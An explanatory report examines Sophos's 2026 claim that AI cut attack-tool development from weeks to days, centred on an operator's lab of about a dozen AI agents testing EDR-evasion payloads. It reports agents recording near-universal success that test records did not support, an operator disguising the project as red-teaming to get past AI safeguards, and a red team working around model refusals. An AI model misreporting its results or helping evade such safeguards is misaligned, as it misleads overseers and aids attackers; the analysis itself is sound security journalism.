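# The Sophos AI Security 2026 report and the claim that AI cuts attack work from weeks to days

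## What is the Sophos report, and what does it say?

*AI Security 2026* is a 23-page report on how artificial intelligence is changing computer crime and the defence against it. Sophos, a British company that sells security software and services, released it on 22 July 2026. Its main finding is that criminals who use AI do familiar attack work faster. In the one case that Sophos documents closely, work that would have taken a human developer weeks took days. The main qualification is that attackers still have to get into a network, move through it and take data out, and Sophos has seen little that defenders would not recognise.

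Sophos states that qualification more firmly in some places than in others. On the report's web page, Sophos (2026) writes that AI is not inventing new attack types, "at least not yet". In the executive summary, it describes the evidence for entirely new types as "limited rather than absent" and adds that this evidence may grow. It is firmest in the conclusion, where it writes that AI has produced no fundamentally new type of intrusion that existing detection systems cannot address. That claim still allows for new kinds of attack that existing systems could catch.

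Other research from the same summer had similar findings. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) rounds up studies released around Black Hat, a large security conference in August. In these studies, attackers and defenders were both moving faster, while deceptive emails, stolen passwords and badly configured systems remained the central risks. Some of this research comes from companies in the same business as Sophos, such as Palo Alto Networks.

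### Who wrote it, and from what

Sophos has made antivirus software since the 1980s and now belongs to Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm. Sophos (2025) announced in February 2025 that it had completed its purchase of Secureworks, another security company, for about $859 million. The purchase included Secureworks' Counter Threat Unit (CTU), which tracks criminal and state hacking groups and supplies much of the report's material on the criminal underground.

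Sophos sells protection for computers, networks, email and cloud systems, along with a service in which its analysts watch a customer's systems and respond to attacks. In the same month as the report, it launched Sophos Fusion, a package of these products that it advertised as working "at AI speed" (Sophos, 2026). One addition, AI Defense, shows a company which AI tools its staff are using, and finding that out is the first step the report recommends. The advice may well be sound, but Sophos earns money when people follow it, and the report's last page invites readers to speak to an adviser. But Sophos has not pushed the AI theme everywhere. The summary line of *Nowhere, man* (2026), another of its reports, says that the hype about AI brought no "sea change for practical defense".

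Sophos draws on the thousands of incidents its monitoring and response analysts investigate each year, its laboratory's analysis of malicious software, the CTU's reading of criminal forums in several languages, and data from the machines and networks of more than 625,000 customer organisations. That last number appears in almost everything Sophos has published about the report. It is the number of organisations Sophos gets data from, not the size of a sample in which anyone counted AI-assisted attacks. Sophos gives no count of such attacks.

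Much of *AI Security 2026* reviews what the security industry has already published. Sophos's own material is mostly individual cases: one attacker's development operation (which Sophos labels STAC6994), a set of forum posts and advertisements, an investment fraud that cost a British victim hundreds of thousands of pounds, and a trial in which Sophos staff ran an AI agent against a network. Most of the statistics come from other companies. Mandiant reported that voice phishing (deception by telephone) was the way in for 11% of intrusions, and IBM reported that more than 300,000 ChatGPT logins were on sale in 2025. The 466.7% rise in active AI agents inside businesses comes from BeyondTrust, as Palmer (2026) makes clear in *AI Agents Now the Enterprises Fastest Growing Exposed Attack Surface*, a news story on the report.

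### How a ransomware attack runs

The operator behind STAC6994 later deployed ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems or data until it pays. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware playbook* (2026) divides a ransomware attack into three stages.

The attacker first gets in, most often by guessing a password, exploiting a flaw in software the victim has not updated, or phishing (tricking someone into giving up a password or opening a malicious file).

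In the next phase, called post-exploitation, the attacker explores the network, steals more passwords and spreads from machine to machine. Attackers often study Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of the accounts, computers and permissions in an organisation's network, because it shows which accounts can reach what. They send orders to the compromised machines through a channel called command and control (C2), and usually try to make its traffic look like ordinary web use.

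In the last stage, attackers steal data, delete any backups they can reach, encrypt the rest and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency. Stealing the data before encrypting it allows double extortion, in which the attackers demand one payment to restore the files and another to keep them from being published. Some groups now skip encryption. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Ransomware Threat Outlook 2025-2027* attributes this shift to theft alone being quick and simple.

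In the middle stage, defenders mainly use endpoint detection and response (EDR), security software on each computer that watches for malicious behaviour and reports or blocks it. If EDR works, dwell time, the time between the attacker's entry and the attack's detection, is short. Attackers therefore work on EDR evasion, which means changing their malicious software so that EDR does not detect or stop it. They write a version, run it against the security product, see what it catches, and try again.

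This tool development is preparation and belongs to none of the three stages. An attacker can do it before choosing a victim and use the results on many. Faster preparation lets the attacker arrive with newer tools or replace a blocked one sooner, but it does not by itself shorten the time a given victim has between break-in and encryption. The attacker who builds a tool may also not be the one who uses it. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes each function in an attack as something one criminal can sell to another. Under "ransomware as a service", developers lease out the ransomware for a share of the ransom. The paper also reports that many victims learn what has happened only at the very end of the attack.

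Legitimate testers do much the same preparatory work. Red teams, which are groups of security staff who attack a system with its owner's permission to test it, also build tools to get past EDR. This overlap makes it hard to tell from the code alone whether an attacker or a tester wrote it. The STAC6994 operator described the project as a red-team framework, probably to get around the safeguards (the training, filters and account checks that AI companies use to try to prevent misuse of their models).

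The AI products that attackers use for this preparatory work are the same ones that ordinary programmers use. An AI agent is a language model with a goal and a set of tools, which works in steps and reads each result before choosing the next step. A coding assistant, such as Cursor, is software in which AI agents write, run and revise code for a developer. Agents are well suited to the cycle of writing, testing and rewriting that evasion requires, because each test gives them a result to work from. The operator in STAC6994 had about a dozen agents.

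AI can help attackers at other points too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists research into software flaws, fake video and audio, and negotiation with the victim. The Centre also writes in its playbook that AI agents can compress reconnaissance, exploitation and encryption from days or weeks into minutes, which goes well beyond anything in the Sophos case. That would change the attack itself, while Sophos documents in detail a change in how attackers prepare.

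### The eight findings

Sophos lists eight key findings, which come down to the following:

1. AI is shortening attack timelines and has not produced new types of attack.
2. Attackers now harvest the logins and keys around companies' AI services, including OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one online service act in another on a user's behalf without the password.
3. The criminal underground is taking up AI gradually, as it would any new tool, and some of its members remain openly sceptical.
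4. Attackers are planting malicious code in the software and extensions that AI developers rely on.
5. AI-assisted deception, with cloned voices and invented personas, has moved from experiment to regular use.
6. The time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation is shrinking faster than the time organisations take to patch.
7. Investigators can rarely prove that an attacker used AI, so AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can show.
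8. AI models cut hours of an analyst's investigation to minutes when the attack pattern is known, but they do not replace the systems that spot the attack in the first place.

Sophos could describe STAC6994 because the operator left the development files on a device its analysts could examine. Most attackers do not, and finished malware seldom shows who or what wrote it. This plausibly explains why Sophos has no larger set of cases, but it also means the headline finding relies on a case that Sophos itself calls unusual.

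Readers of Sophos' press release, *AI Is Compressing Cyberattack Timelines and Targeting Ungoverned AI Identities* (2026), would have missed the difficulty of proof, which is not among its five key findings. The release also makes stronger claims than the report in places. It opens with a general claim that attackers "collapse attack workflows from weeks to days", while the report applies the comparison to one operator's development and testing. It also says the report identifies companies' adoption of AI as the fastest-growing source of new exposure, a claim that news coverage repeated. The report warns at length about that exposure but does not rank it against other sources.

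### Two kinds of AI threat

Sophos divides AI threats into malicious use of AI, where attackers use it as a tool, and malicious targeting of AI, where they attack AI systems. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, a companion post from Sophos, explains these categories most fully.

Malicious use of AI has three grades, in rising order of autonomy. In the first, an AI-generated attack, a person directs the attack and uses code, a fake website or a phishing message that a model produced. One attacker had Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT write scripts for use against Mexican government bodies. In another case, a ransomware group pressed its victim to pay by sending it a detailed analysis of the stolen data, including the legal risks. Sophos strongly suspects that a model wrote the analysis.

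An AI-augmented attack uses a model while the attack is running. One example is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's computer emergency response team attributes with moderate confidence to the Russian state group APT28. It queried an open-weight model (one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone can run it) and received commands suited to each machine. Because the commands varied, defenders could learn much less from studying the malware file itself.

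In an AI-orchestrated attack, a person sets the goal and the AI carries out the steps. The best-documented example is a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against about thirty organisations, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the work. Sophos regards the campaign as an anomaly and does not see a trend yet.

The report does not say which grade STAC6994 belongs to, but by Sophos' definitions the case fits the lowest, an AI-generated attack. The companion post's first example of that grade is code that a coding assistant such as Cursor writes and a human then deploys, and Sophos found no evidence of AI inside the malware that the operator deployed. The case is still hard to grade because the agents coordinated one another through much of a development cycle, and Sophos' technical post on it, *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, has a section headed "AI-orchestrated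 activity". The scale measures only what AI does during an attack, so it leaves out the preparation, where the report has its best evidence of AI use.

The other half of the scheme, malicious targeting, covers fake versions of popular AI tools, coding agents that install poisoned software, tampering with a model's training data, and attempts to copy a model or extract that data. Sophos separates the two halves because they need different defences. Malicious use is mainly a problem of volume and pace, and existing detection may catch a lot of it. Policy and careful design do more against malicious targeting, which exploits trust in software and suppliers. The separation also helps prevent misleading statistics. A 300% rise in "AI-related incidents" would mean little if the count combined phishing emails written by a chatbot with coding agents that had installed corrupted packages.

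### From discovery to publication

Sophos found the STAC6994 operation in May 2026, according to the report's opening letter by chief technology officer John Peterson. An unfamiliar device had registered in a customer's environment and set off alerts about malicious files. Sophos published the technical post on 2 June. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) appeared the same day and includes comments from Rafe Pilling, Sophos's director of threat intelligence. He would not name the ransomware group because investigations were ongoing. *AI Security 2026* is dated 20 July on its last page and came out on 22 July.

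Sophos's emphasis shifted in those seven weeks. In June, its researchers wrote in their subtitle that humans drove the workflow. They described AI's part in developing the malware as limited and gave no estimate in weeks or days. The weeks-to-days comparison came in the July report, where Peterson made it the subject of the whole document.

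## How did the STAC6994 operation use AI agents?

The operator behind STAC6994 ran a small malware laboratory with about a dozen AI agents. Their jobs included reading published security research, helping to write and revise code, preparing test machines, testing malicious programs against commercial EDR products and recording the results. A person assigned the agents their roles and reviewed the test results. Nearly all the public evidence comes from Sophos' technical post of 2 June and a short case study in the July report. The two accounts match on most points, though Sophos described the AI's role as somewhat larger in July.

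### The unfamiliar machine

Computers that run Sophos' security software register in the customer's account in Sophos' cloud service and send their alerts there. In May 2026, an unfamiliar computer registered in one customer's account and set off alerts about malicious files, which Sophos traced to a folder named "test" among the user's documents. Sophos adds in the July report that the machine was continuously generating payloads, the malicious code that an attacker wants to run on a victim's computer.

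It is less clear where this computer was. In the press release, Sophos places the operation "inside a customer's network", and Peterson does the same in his opening letter to the report. In June, Sophos wrote only that the machine had registered in a customer's account, and that the lab's virtual machines ran on the attacker's own device. A computer can usually register in such an account from anywhere on the internet if someone installs a copy of the software tied to that account. The operator needed a working copy of Sophos' product to test against, so one plausible explanation is that they got hold of a customer's installer and used it in their own lab, where the product would have exposed their malware tests by reporting back to Sophos. Sophos has not said how the machine came to be in the account.

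Analysts found four kinds of malicious material on the machine:

- Settings files for Cobalt Strike, a commercial product for simulating attacks that criminals also use widely. These made the traffic between a compromised computer and its controller look like ordinary web requests.
- A C2 channel that ran through the messaging service Telegram, so that a victim's computer would exchange data with Telegram and never directly with the attacker's server.
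- A small program hosted by Cloudflare, a company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic. It passed messages on to the real C2 server and hid that server's location.
- Python scripts that inserted malicious code into legitimate Windows programs, which went on working as before.

Attackers used all of these methods long before they had AI agents. Telegram and Cloudflare are useful to them because many organisations cannot block either service without disrupting their own staff. The Sophos detections that apply to the case mostly cover well-known public tools, including BloodHound, which maps permissions in Active Directory. Sophos writes in the conclusion of the July report that every component was familiar "except the development process".

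Many of the Python scripts on the machine were in Russian, and Sophos judged that an AI model had written parts of them. It does not estimate how large those parts were.

The analysts then found a Git repository, which stores code and the history of its changes. It had two main components. One was a lab for developing malware and testing it against EDR products, where the AI agents worked. The other was a control panel for exploring a victim's Active Directory. Sophos says a reasoning language model did not run this panel.

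### The lab

The operator built the lab with Ludus, a platform that security professionals use to set up test networks quickly. Ludus creates virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside a real one. A tester can run something destructive on a virtual machine, then wipe it and start again from a clean copy.

The lab had four machines. Three ran Windows Server 2022. One of these had Sophos' EDR product, one had CrowdStrike's competing product, and one had no EDR. The fourth machine ran Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and served as the C2 server. It used Sliver, a free tool that does much the same job as Cobalt Strike.

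The machine without EDR was a control. When a payload fails on a protected machine, the security product may have stopped it, or the payload may not work. If the same payload runs on the control machine, the tester knows that the product stopped it. An AI agent needs this comparison at least as much as a human tester does, because without it the agent could spend many rounds disguising a payload that failed only because of a bug.

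The C2 server probably supplied the other half of the test. A payload that ran could contact the server, which would signal to the operator that it had worked. But a payload could pass this test and still be detected, because EDR can let a program run while sending an alert to an analyst elsewhere. The operator may never have seen the alerts that led Sophos to the lab.

Sophos' accounts differ on how the operator tested against Windows Defender, Microsoft's security software. According to Peterson's letter, Sophos, CrowdStrike and Defender each had its own virtual machine. The June post names Defender among the targets but lists no machine for it, and the July case study does not mention Defender. Windows Server normally comes with Defender's antivirus component, so the operator may have used the machine without EDR to test against Defender. Doing so would have made that machine a poorer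 control, because Defender could have blocked a payload there too.

### The agents and their jobs

The operator worked in Cursor, a coding assistant, and wrote a description of each agent's role and function. Sophos mentioned "multiple" agents in June, and the figure of about 12 appeared in July.

One agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic had released in November 2025. It handled what Sophos calls core operations and set the rules for the other agents. Another agent tested tools against the EDR products. The rest had supporting jobs:

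- setting up virtual machines;
- writing documentation;
- operational security, which here means removing clues that could expose the operator or the tools;
- stress-testing proxies, the relay computers that hide where an attacker's traffic comes from.

These descriptions account for six jobs, so some of the dozen agents must have shared a job or had one that Sophos does not describe. Sophos also does not say which models ran the agents other than the coordinator. Its later findings about GOLD OGRE, a ransomware group that had used AI to test its tools against EDR, offer a hint. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026), the group at first used Anthropic's models almost exclusively and added others as it moved from building tools to breaking into networks.

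Apart from the malware, the operation organised its AI agents in an ordinary way. Programmers often give each agent a narrow job, because a model tends to follow a short set of instructions more reliably than a long one, and because several agents can work at once. In this lab, tests ran in parallel on the Sophos, CrowdStrike and control machines. Much of the delegated work was the tedious part of software development, such as rebuilding the test machines, recording what happened and checking that the relays still worked. Without the agents, a criminal working alone would have to do all of it.

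The agents sent their work to Git through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside tools and data. This let them record problems in the code and save changes (commits). Peterson writes in his letter that every result went into version control and the next round improved on it.

The repository may have mattered more to the agents than it would have to a human developer. Sophos notes that most AI assistants used by defenders start each session with no memory of the previous one. An agent with the same limitation could repeat a failed experiment, but if the code and test results are in a repository, it can look up what earlier rounds tried and how they ended. Sophos does not say how far the operator's agents relied on the repository in this way.

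### From a published article to a test

The operator had also written a playbook, a set of instructions for the agents to follow when they built out the testing framework. Its raw material was the blog of SpecterOps, a company that simulates attacks for its clients and publishes research on the methods. The operator had copied articles from the blog in bulk. For each article, the playbook told the agents to:

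1. read the article;
2. extract the attack techniques in it;
3. match each technique to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that an American non-profit organisation maintains;
4. work out the steps and tools needed to reproduce the technique, drawing on an existing repository;
5. prepare the lab;
6. carry out the technique;
7. report the findings.

The third step matches each technique to the ATT&CK catalogue, which gives it a standard name and number. Security companies often describe the same technique in different words, so an agent can use these labels to recognise when two articles cover the same one. The operator can also see which kinds of technique the lab has already tried. Defenders and red teams use the catalogue for similar purposes.

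Files in the repository suggested to Sophos that the operator had looked beyond SpecterOps and found possible ways around EDR in research blogs from the security companies Kaspersky, Palo Alto Networks and Bishop Fox. There was also material from X and Telegram, though Sophos could not tell whether it had influenced the tools.

Security companies publish such research so that defenders can prepare, but criminals have always read it too. The agents could take over the work of turning a published technique into a working test. An article may leave out steps, be written for a different version of Windows or describe the idea without code, and a human developer has to fill those gaps one article at a time. SC Media's *AI accelerates development of ransomware toolkit with EDR evasion capabilities* also highlights the agents that searched security posts for ways around EDR. Nothing Sophos has published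 indicates that the agents discovered a technique of their own.

The playbook is evidence of what the operator asked the agents to do, which may differ from what they did. In June, Sophos wrote only that the agents "were tasked with" these steps. In its July case study, it stated as fact that the agents read the articles, extracted the techniques and carried them out. Sophos cites recovered files for this but does not describe any technique that went from article to finished test. The repository held the agents' reports, which is strong evidence that they took part in the testing. How often they completed all seven steps without help is unknown.

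Sophos also drew a diagram of the wider development process that included these tests. The developer starts with the payload's core logic, then codes with AI assistance, generates a variant and tests it in the lab. The developer next uses AI to help investigate why the EDR product detected the variant or why the variant failed, then adjusts the code or its settings and repeats the cycle. A version that meets the operator's goals moves on to "operational staging", meaning preparation for use in a real attack.

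A language model seems likely to have helped most with the analysis step. A developer often learns from a failed test only that the program stopped or that the security product removed it. The developer then has to guess which feature of the program led to its detection, change that feature and try again. A model can propose several explanations at once and write the code to test each of them. Some will be wrong, but a wrong guess wastes little time when a virtual machine can run the next test within minutes.

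### What the payload generator made

The lab's central component was a Python tool that produced the programs for testing. It wrapped a raw payload in a loader, a program that runs the payload on the victim's computer. The loader could have several layers. An encryption layer scrambled the payload so that a scanner looking for known malicious code would not recognise it. Other layers tried to avoid behaviour that security software watches for, or started the code in a less common way. The tool's output was a Windows program or a DLL, a library file that other Windows programs load. Most of the payloads were written in the programming languages Rust and Go.

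The operator meant these files to get past EDR as well as antivirus software, which compares a file with known malware, and sandboxes, which run a suspicious file on an isolated machine and record what it does. A disguise that defeats one of these defenses may not work against the others, so an attacker has reason to combine several layers of disguise and test the combinations.

The generator was modular. Whoever ran it named an evasion technique, and it built a payload that used that technique. This suits experiments, because a tester can keep the payload the same, change only the wrapping and see whether the result changes. It also suits AI agents, which can rerun such a tool with different settings instead of writing a new program each time.

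Sophos counted nearly 80 modules made with this tool, which tested more than 70 techniques. These figures measure how much the operator tried, not how many techniques got past an EDR product, how many the operator used against a victim, or how much of the code came from AI. Early tests mostly failed. The agents later reported almost universal success, but Sophos found that the test records did not necessarily support those reports.

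Sophos' wording has also changed on this point. Sophos wrote in its June post that the modules "tested" the techniques, but in Peterson's letter and the press release it wrote that the operation "produced" more than 70 evasion techniques. That could lead a reader to think that AI agents had invented 70 ways to defeat security software. The June wording is the better guide, because the operator took ideas from published research and Peterson writes in his letter that the methods were not new.

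### The Active Directory panel

The repository's other main component, the Active Directory panel, was for use after a break-in. It automated the routine a person can follow to explore a victim's directory by hand, which is to run one query, read the answer and decide what to ask next.

According to Sophos, the panel collected the results of completed tasks, chose the next step from a predefined set of actions, and sent new tasks to remote agents. It reassessed the situation when the results came back. In this kind of software, "agents" normally means small programs that an attacker has placed on compromised computers to carry out orders, and they need not contain any AI.

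From the outside, such a panel can look a lot like an AI agent, because both work in a loop where the last result affects the next step. But someone had written the panel's possible next steps in advance, much as a company writes the menu for an automated telephone line. If a search turned up a certain kind of account, for example, the software could follow the branch written for that kind of account. A language model can also interpret unforeseen results and put together steps that nobody listed beforehand. Sophos concluded that the panel resembled AI-driven automation but was not "an autonomously reasoning" language model.

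Some news coverage blurred this distinction. SC Media describes an "AI-powered ransomware attack toolkit" that automates Active Directory discovery. The phrase suggests that AI makes decisions inside the victim's network, but Sophos found no sign of that in the panel. AI agents may well have helped to write the panel, which sat in the same repository as their other work.

A fixed menu suits a criminal because it behaves the same way every time, costs nothing to run and does not need to contact an AI company during an attack. That contact can expose the attacker. Sophos names traffic to AI services as one of the few reliable signs by which defenders could detect LameHug, malware that got its commands from a hosted model. An operator who uses AI to build a tool but deploys it without AI avoids this risk.

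### Who did what

Sophos describes the division of labour most directly in its June post, where it writes that AI's role in malware development was "more limited" and consisted mainly of coordinating workflows and supporting experiments. Sophos describes the route to getting past EDR as a structured cycle of engineering tests that included human review. The diagram fits this description, since Sophos labels only the coding and the analysis of failures, out of seven steps, as AI-assisted.

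This is hard to reconcile fully with the playbook, in which agents also prepare the lab and carry out the tests. Sophos does not explain the difference. The labels may mark only the steps where a model's judgment mattered most, or the agents may have done less in practice than they were instructed to do. It would help to know how often the human stepped in, since "human review" could mean anything from reading a summary at the end of each day to approving every change.

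Some coverage was more definite than Sophos about the human role. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools* says the most important finding is what the AI did not do, and that the cycle relied on human review "at each turn". Sophos wrote only that the cycle included human review. The magazine's broader point still holds, because a person chose the goal, set up the lab, defined the agents' roles and later used the output in real attacks.

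In August, Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* put the STAC6994 case in the lowest grade of the company's autonomy scale, AI-generated attacks. Sophos researchers had not confirmed any AI-orchestrated attacks in their own casework. Sophos' earlier guide to the scale compares an AI-generated attack to a car with a human at the wheel and AI in the passenger seat. In STAC6994, the coordinating agent gave rules to other agents, but a person was directing the project.

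The same August article describes a case in which the division of work between human and AI is easier to see. An attacker had built a remote-control program with an AI coding agent, and the repository's history listed commits from an account named "claude" alongside the human developer's. Sophos calls this the only case in its data where it could trace the development directly from the attacker's source code and commit history. Sophos has described the STAC6994 repository in general terms and has not published a similar breakdown, so outsiders cannot check how much of the code the AI and the human developers each wrote.

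Sophos found no sign of AI inside the deployed malware, so defenders could treat it as ordinary malicious software. An EDR product could assess its behaviour regardless of how the attacker had made it. AI could still affect defenders indirectly by giving the operator more variants to choose from and replacements for those that a product already blocked.

Sophos also concludes that AI agents used in this way lower the barrier to entry for sophisticated attacks. STAC6994 is weak evidence for that. The operator assembled a test network with a control machine, used two professional attack frameworks, connected a dozen agents to version control and gave each one a job. This looks more like the work of a fairly capable developer who used AI to do more of a job they already understood. A beginner could perhaps have asked a model for advice on all of this, and Sophos has not published enough about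 the operator's instructions to rule that out.

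## Does the evidence support "weeks to days"?

The evidence makes it plausible that AI saved a lot of time in the STAC6994 lab, but it does not support a specific figure. Sophos claims that the operator took days to develop and test EDR evasion tools that would have taken a human developer weeks. It has published no timestamps or commit history to show that the work took days, and no method for estimating that it would otherwise have taken weeks. The comparison is an expert's estimate of what would have happened without AI, and it comes from one case. Outsiders also cannot tell how many of the tools worked, which matters as much as how quickly the agents made them.

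### What exactly took days

Sophos words the claim in several ways. The first key finding of the July report compares the pace of the agents' evasion work with that of "a human developer". Peterson's letter compares weeks of manual iteration with days of automated iteration, and the case study says that the "full cycle" shrank from weeks to days. None of these makes clear when the timing begins. The operator also had to set up the lab, write the agents' roles and the playbook, and build the payload generator. If the days cover only the rounds of testing that followed, the whole project took longer than the claim suggests.

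Sophos could probably document the "days" half of the claim, because the operation stored its results in Git, which records a time for each saved change. Those times are imperfect evidence, since they come from the developer's own computer and show how long a project lasted, not necessarily how many hours anyone worked on it. But the dates of the first and last test would still let readers check that half of the comparison, and other criminals would learn nothing from them. Sophos may have withheld the dates because its investigation was still running.

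The "weeks" figure is Sophos's guess at how long a developer would have taken without AI. Nobody did the same work that way, so no file on the machine could document it. Sophos does not say how skilled this imagined developer was, whether they worked alone, or whether they would have tried more than 70 techniques or stopped after the ten most promising. Its researchers study malware for a living, so their guess deserves more weight than most people's, but it is still very loose. "Weeks to days" could mean a cut from two weeks to six days, which is a 2.3-fold speed-up, or from eight weeks to two days, which is a 28-fold one.

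This gap is strange because Sophos promises in the report's opening letter to make the case about speed "with data". In the conclusion, it also asks the industry to settle questions about AI by measurement and to show its work.

### How many of the tools worked?

The agents reported almost universal success, but the test output that Sophos recovered did not necessarily support those reports. In June, Sophos said the reason for the mismatch was unclear. Rafe Pilling told Help Net Security that Sophos lacked the data to explain it fully, but that hallucination had likely played a part.

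A language model hallucinates when it states something false as confidently as something true. An agent told to get a payload past EDR and write up the result can therefore record a success that never happened. Alternatively, the agents may have counted a payload as successful because it ran, even though the EDR product had sent an alert. Some of the test records may also be missing, in which case the agents could have been right more often than the files show. ZeroFox, another security company, concludes that AI probably did shorten the development and testing, and that the mismatch is a reason to be cautious about any result an AI reports on its own work.

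The mismatch weakens the speed claim because measuring a speed-up means comparing how long two methods take to reach the same result. Suppose a human developer needs three weeks to make ten working tools, and the agents make 70 tools in four days. If 50 of the 70 work, the agents are far ahead. If only five work, and the operator needs another week to find out which five, the agents have produced five working tools in eleven days, which is about the same rate as the human's.

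False successes can also do more damage than plain failures. Later rounds build on the recorded results, so one wrong entry can send the agents in the wrong direction. An operator who trusts the record may use a tool in a victim's network and set off the alarm the tool was supposed to avoid.

Ordinary software companies have had a similar problem. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, who examined work records from more than 700 companies. After the companies introduced AI agents, they produced 30% more lines of code, but the researchers found no statistically significant increase in software releases. The average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, because people still had to review most of the extra code. Sophos' figure of nearly 80 modules is closer to a count of lines of code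 than of releases. The STAC6994 test cycle also included human review, and Sophos does not say how long that took.

At least some of the tools may have worked, since the operator later deployed ransomware and stole data, and Peterson writes that the operator used the lab's output to do it. Sophos has not said which modules the operator used or whether they got past EDR on a victim's computers. An attack can also succeed because the victim has no EDR on an important machine, or because nobody reads the alerts.

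Agents that fail often could still be useful to a criminal. Gambit Security studied attacks by the Aurora ransomware group (also spelled Aur0ra) and found that the group had used Cursor's agent inside victims' networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026) quotes Gambit's finding that most commands failed at the first attempt. The attackers refined them, and some eventually worked. A failed attempt causes little delay when an agent can try again within minutes, provided that someone can tell a failure from a success.

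### Where Sophos' accounts differ

Sophos' accounts differ in ways that affect how far the speed claim can be trusted. For example, Peterson's letter is the only account in which Windows Defender has its own test machine. If Defender didn't have one, a reported success against it is hard to interpret. Testing 70 techniques against three products would require at least 210 results.

The effect of faster development also depends on where the lab was, which is uncertain. If the operator was building tools inside a customer's network, as the letter and press release describe, the victim could have caught them on any day of development, and faster development would have directly shortened the attack. The more technical June post makes it more likely that the lab was on the operator's own computer, where they could have developed tools without that risk.

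The most serious difference is over what happened to the tools. In the press release, Sophos writes that its intelligence work let it stay ahead of the threat, "defeating attacks before they made it into the wild". In the report released the same day, Sophos calls the framework "a production tool for real intrusions" and says that the operator used its output to deploy ransomware. On 2 June, Sophos had already linked the development work to known ransomware and data theft operations. Pilling had also described the group as active and affecting organisations around the world. ZeroFox cites logs from the operator's Cobalt Strike software that contain references to a ransom note and to organisations named on a ransomware leak site.

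Sophos may have blocked particular modules before anyone used them against its own customers. That would be a success and would fit both statements. But someone who read only the press release would conclude that the tools never reached a victim, and the report contradicts that.

### VoidLink, a case with dates

The timeline of VoidLink, a malware framework for breaking into and controlling cloud systems, is much better documented because its developer accidentally left planning files, source code and test results in an open directory on a server. According to Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026), the earliest planning document is dated 27 November 2025. A test file from 4 December describes a working program of more than 88,000 lines. By then someone had submitted a compiled copy to VirusTotal, a public service that scans suspicious files, which provides a date that does not depend on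 the developer's computer.

Check Point puts the time to a first working version at under a week, and Sophos cites Verizon's figure of six days. The real time may have been slightly longer, because Check Point can date the start of the project only to late November. The developer also started with a file describing the design and a small existing codebase. They gave both to their AI coding assistant, TRAE, which rewrote all of the code.

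The comparison with human work is much weaker. The planning files include a 20-week schedule for three teams, and other material presents the project as 30 weeks of engineering. But an AI model wrote the schedules, and Check Point believes that one person did the work attributed to the three teams. Nobody tested whether human programmers would have needed 20 or 30 weeks. In a later digest of AI threats, Check Point Research (2026) nevertheless says that VoidLink "normally would have been" a 30-week effort. The thirtyfold speed-up comes from comparing one week with that 30-week figure, which a model produced in a project plan.

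Other evidence better supports a large speed-up. Check Point's researchers watched VoidLink gain features far faster than its schedule allowed, and at first they took it for the work of a well-resourced team. They also gave the recovered specifications to the ordinary version of the same coding assistant, which produced similar code one stage at a time. They do not say how long this took, and they started from a finished design. But 88,000 lines in seven days is more than 12,000 lines a day, which one person could hardly type, let alone design and test.

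VoidLink makes Sophos' claim more believable because it shows a malware developer working with AI at about the pace Sophos describes. Check Point released dates, the size of the program and a description of the plan, so readers can see which half of the comparison is well supported. Sophos could publish similar details about STAC6994.

### Three days to three hours

In April 2026, Sophos' red team gave OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, a standard set of attack tools and access to one of the company's older internal networks. In *We let OpenClaw loose on an internal network. Here's what it found*, Ross McKerchar, Sophos' chief information security officer, reports that the agent cut Active Directory reconnaissance from three days to three hours. That is eight times faster if a day means eight working hours, or 24 times faster if it means 24 hours. The test also produced 23 findings that the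 company could act on.

This comparison has a sounder basis than the one for STAC6994, because the team does this kind of work regularly and knew roughly how long it took by hand. But it was not a controlled trial. McKerchar does not say that anyone timed a human tester on the same network, and the team chose a network it had not tested for a while, partly so that the agent would find something.

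The three hours also leave out most of the work. Sophos writes in the July report that the team spent longer building the framework that kept the agent from damaging the network or leaking data than running the test. The team wrote its own instructions for the agent, restricted network traffic in and out, and required a person to approve certain actions. With this work included, the saving on the first test would be much smaller, and perhaps zero. The saving would grow on later tests because the team could reuse much of the framework.

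Criminals could skip much of this preparation, since they care less about damaging the victim's network. But they usually have to stay hidden, and the Sophos team did not try to. The agent set off many alerts. McKerchar writes that a stealthy test would have required a different design and would probably have met more refusals from the AI models. The models refused regularly even in this authorised test, and working around the refusals slowed the team down.

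The OpenClaw test measured network exploration, while the STAC6994 claim is about making tools before an attack. The two time savings would add up if an attacker achieved both, but neither is evidence for the size of the other.

### Why time savings need measuring

People who use AI can be badly wrong about how much time it saves them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed this in a 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they regularly worked on. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The programmers had defined the tasks beforehand, so using AI could not change what each task included.

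Most of the programmers chose Cursor, the coding assistant that the STAC6994 operator would later use, with Claude models from that period. They expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Even after finishing, the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, according to Davison's article for IBM, *Does AI really make coding faster?* Their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points for work they had just done themselves, whereas Sophos was estimating the speed of a stranger's work from files.

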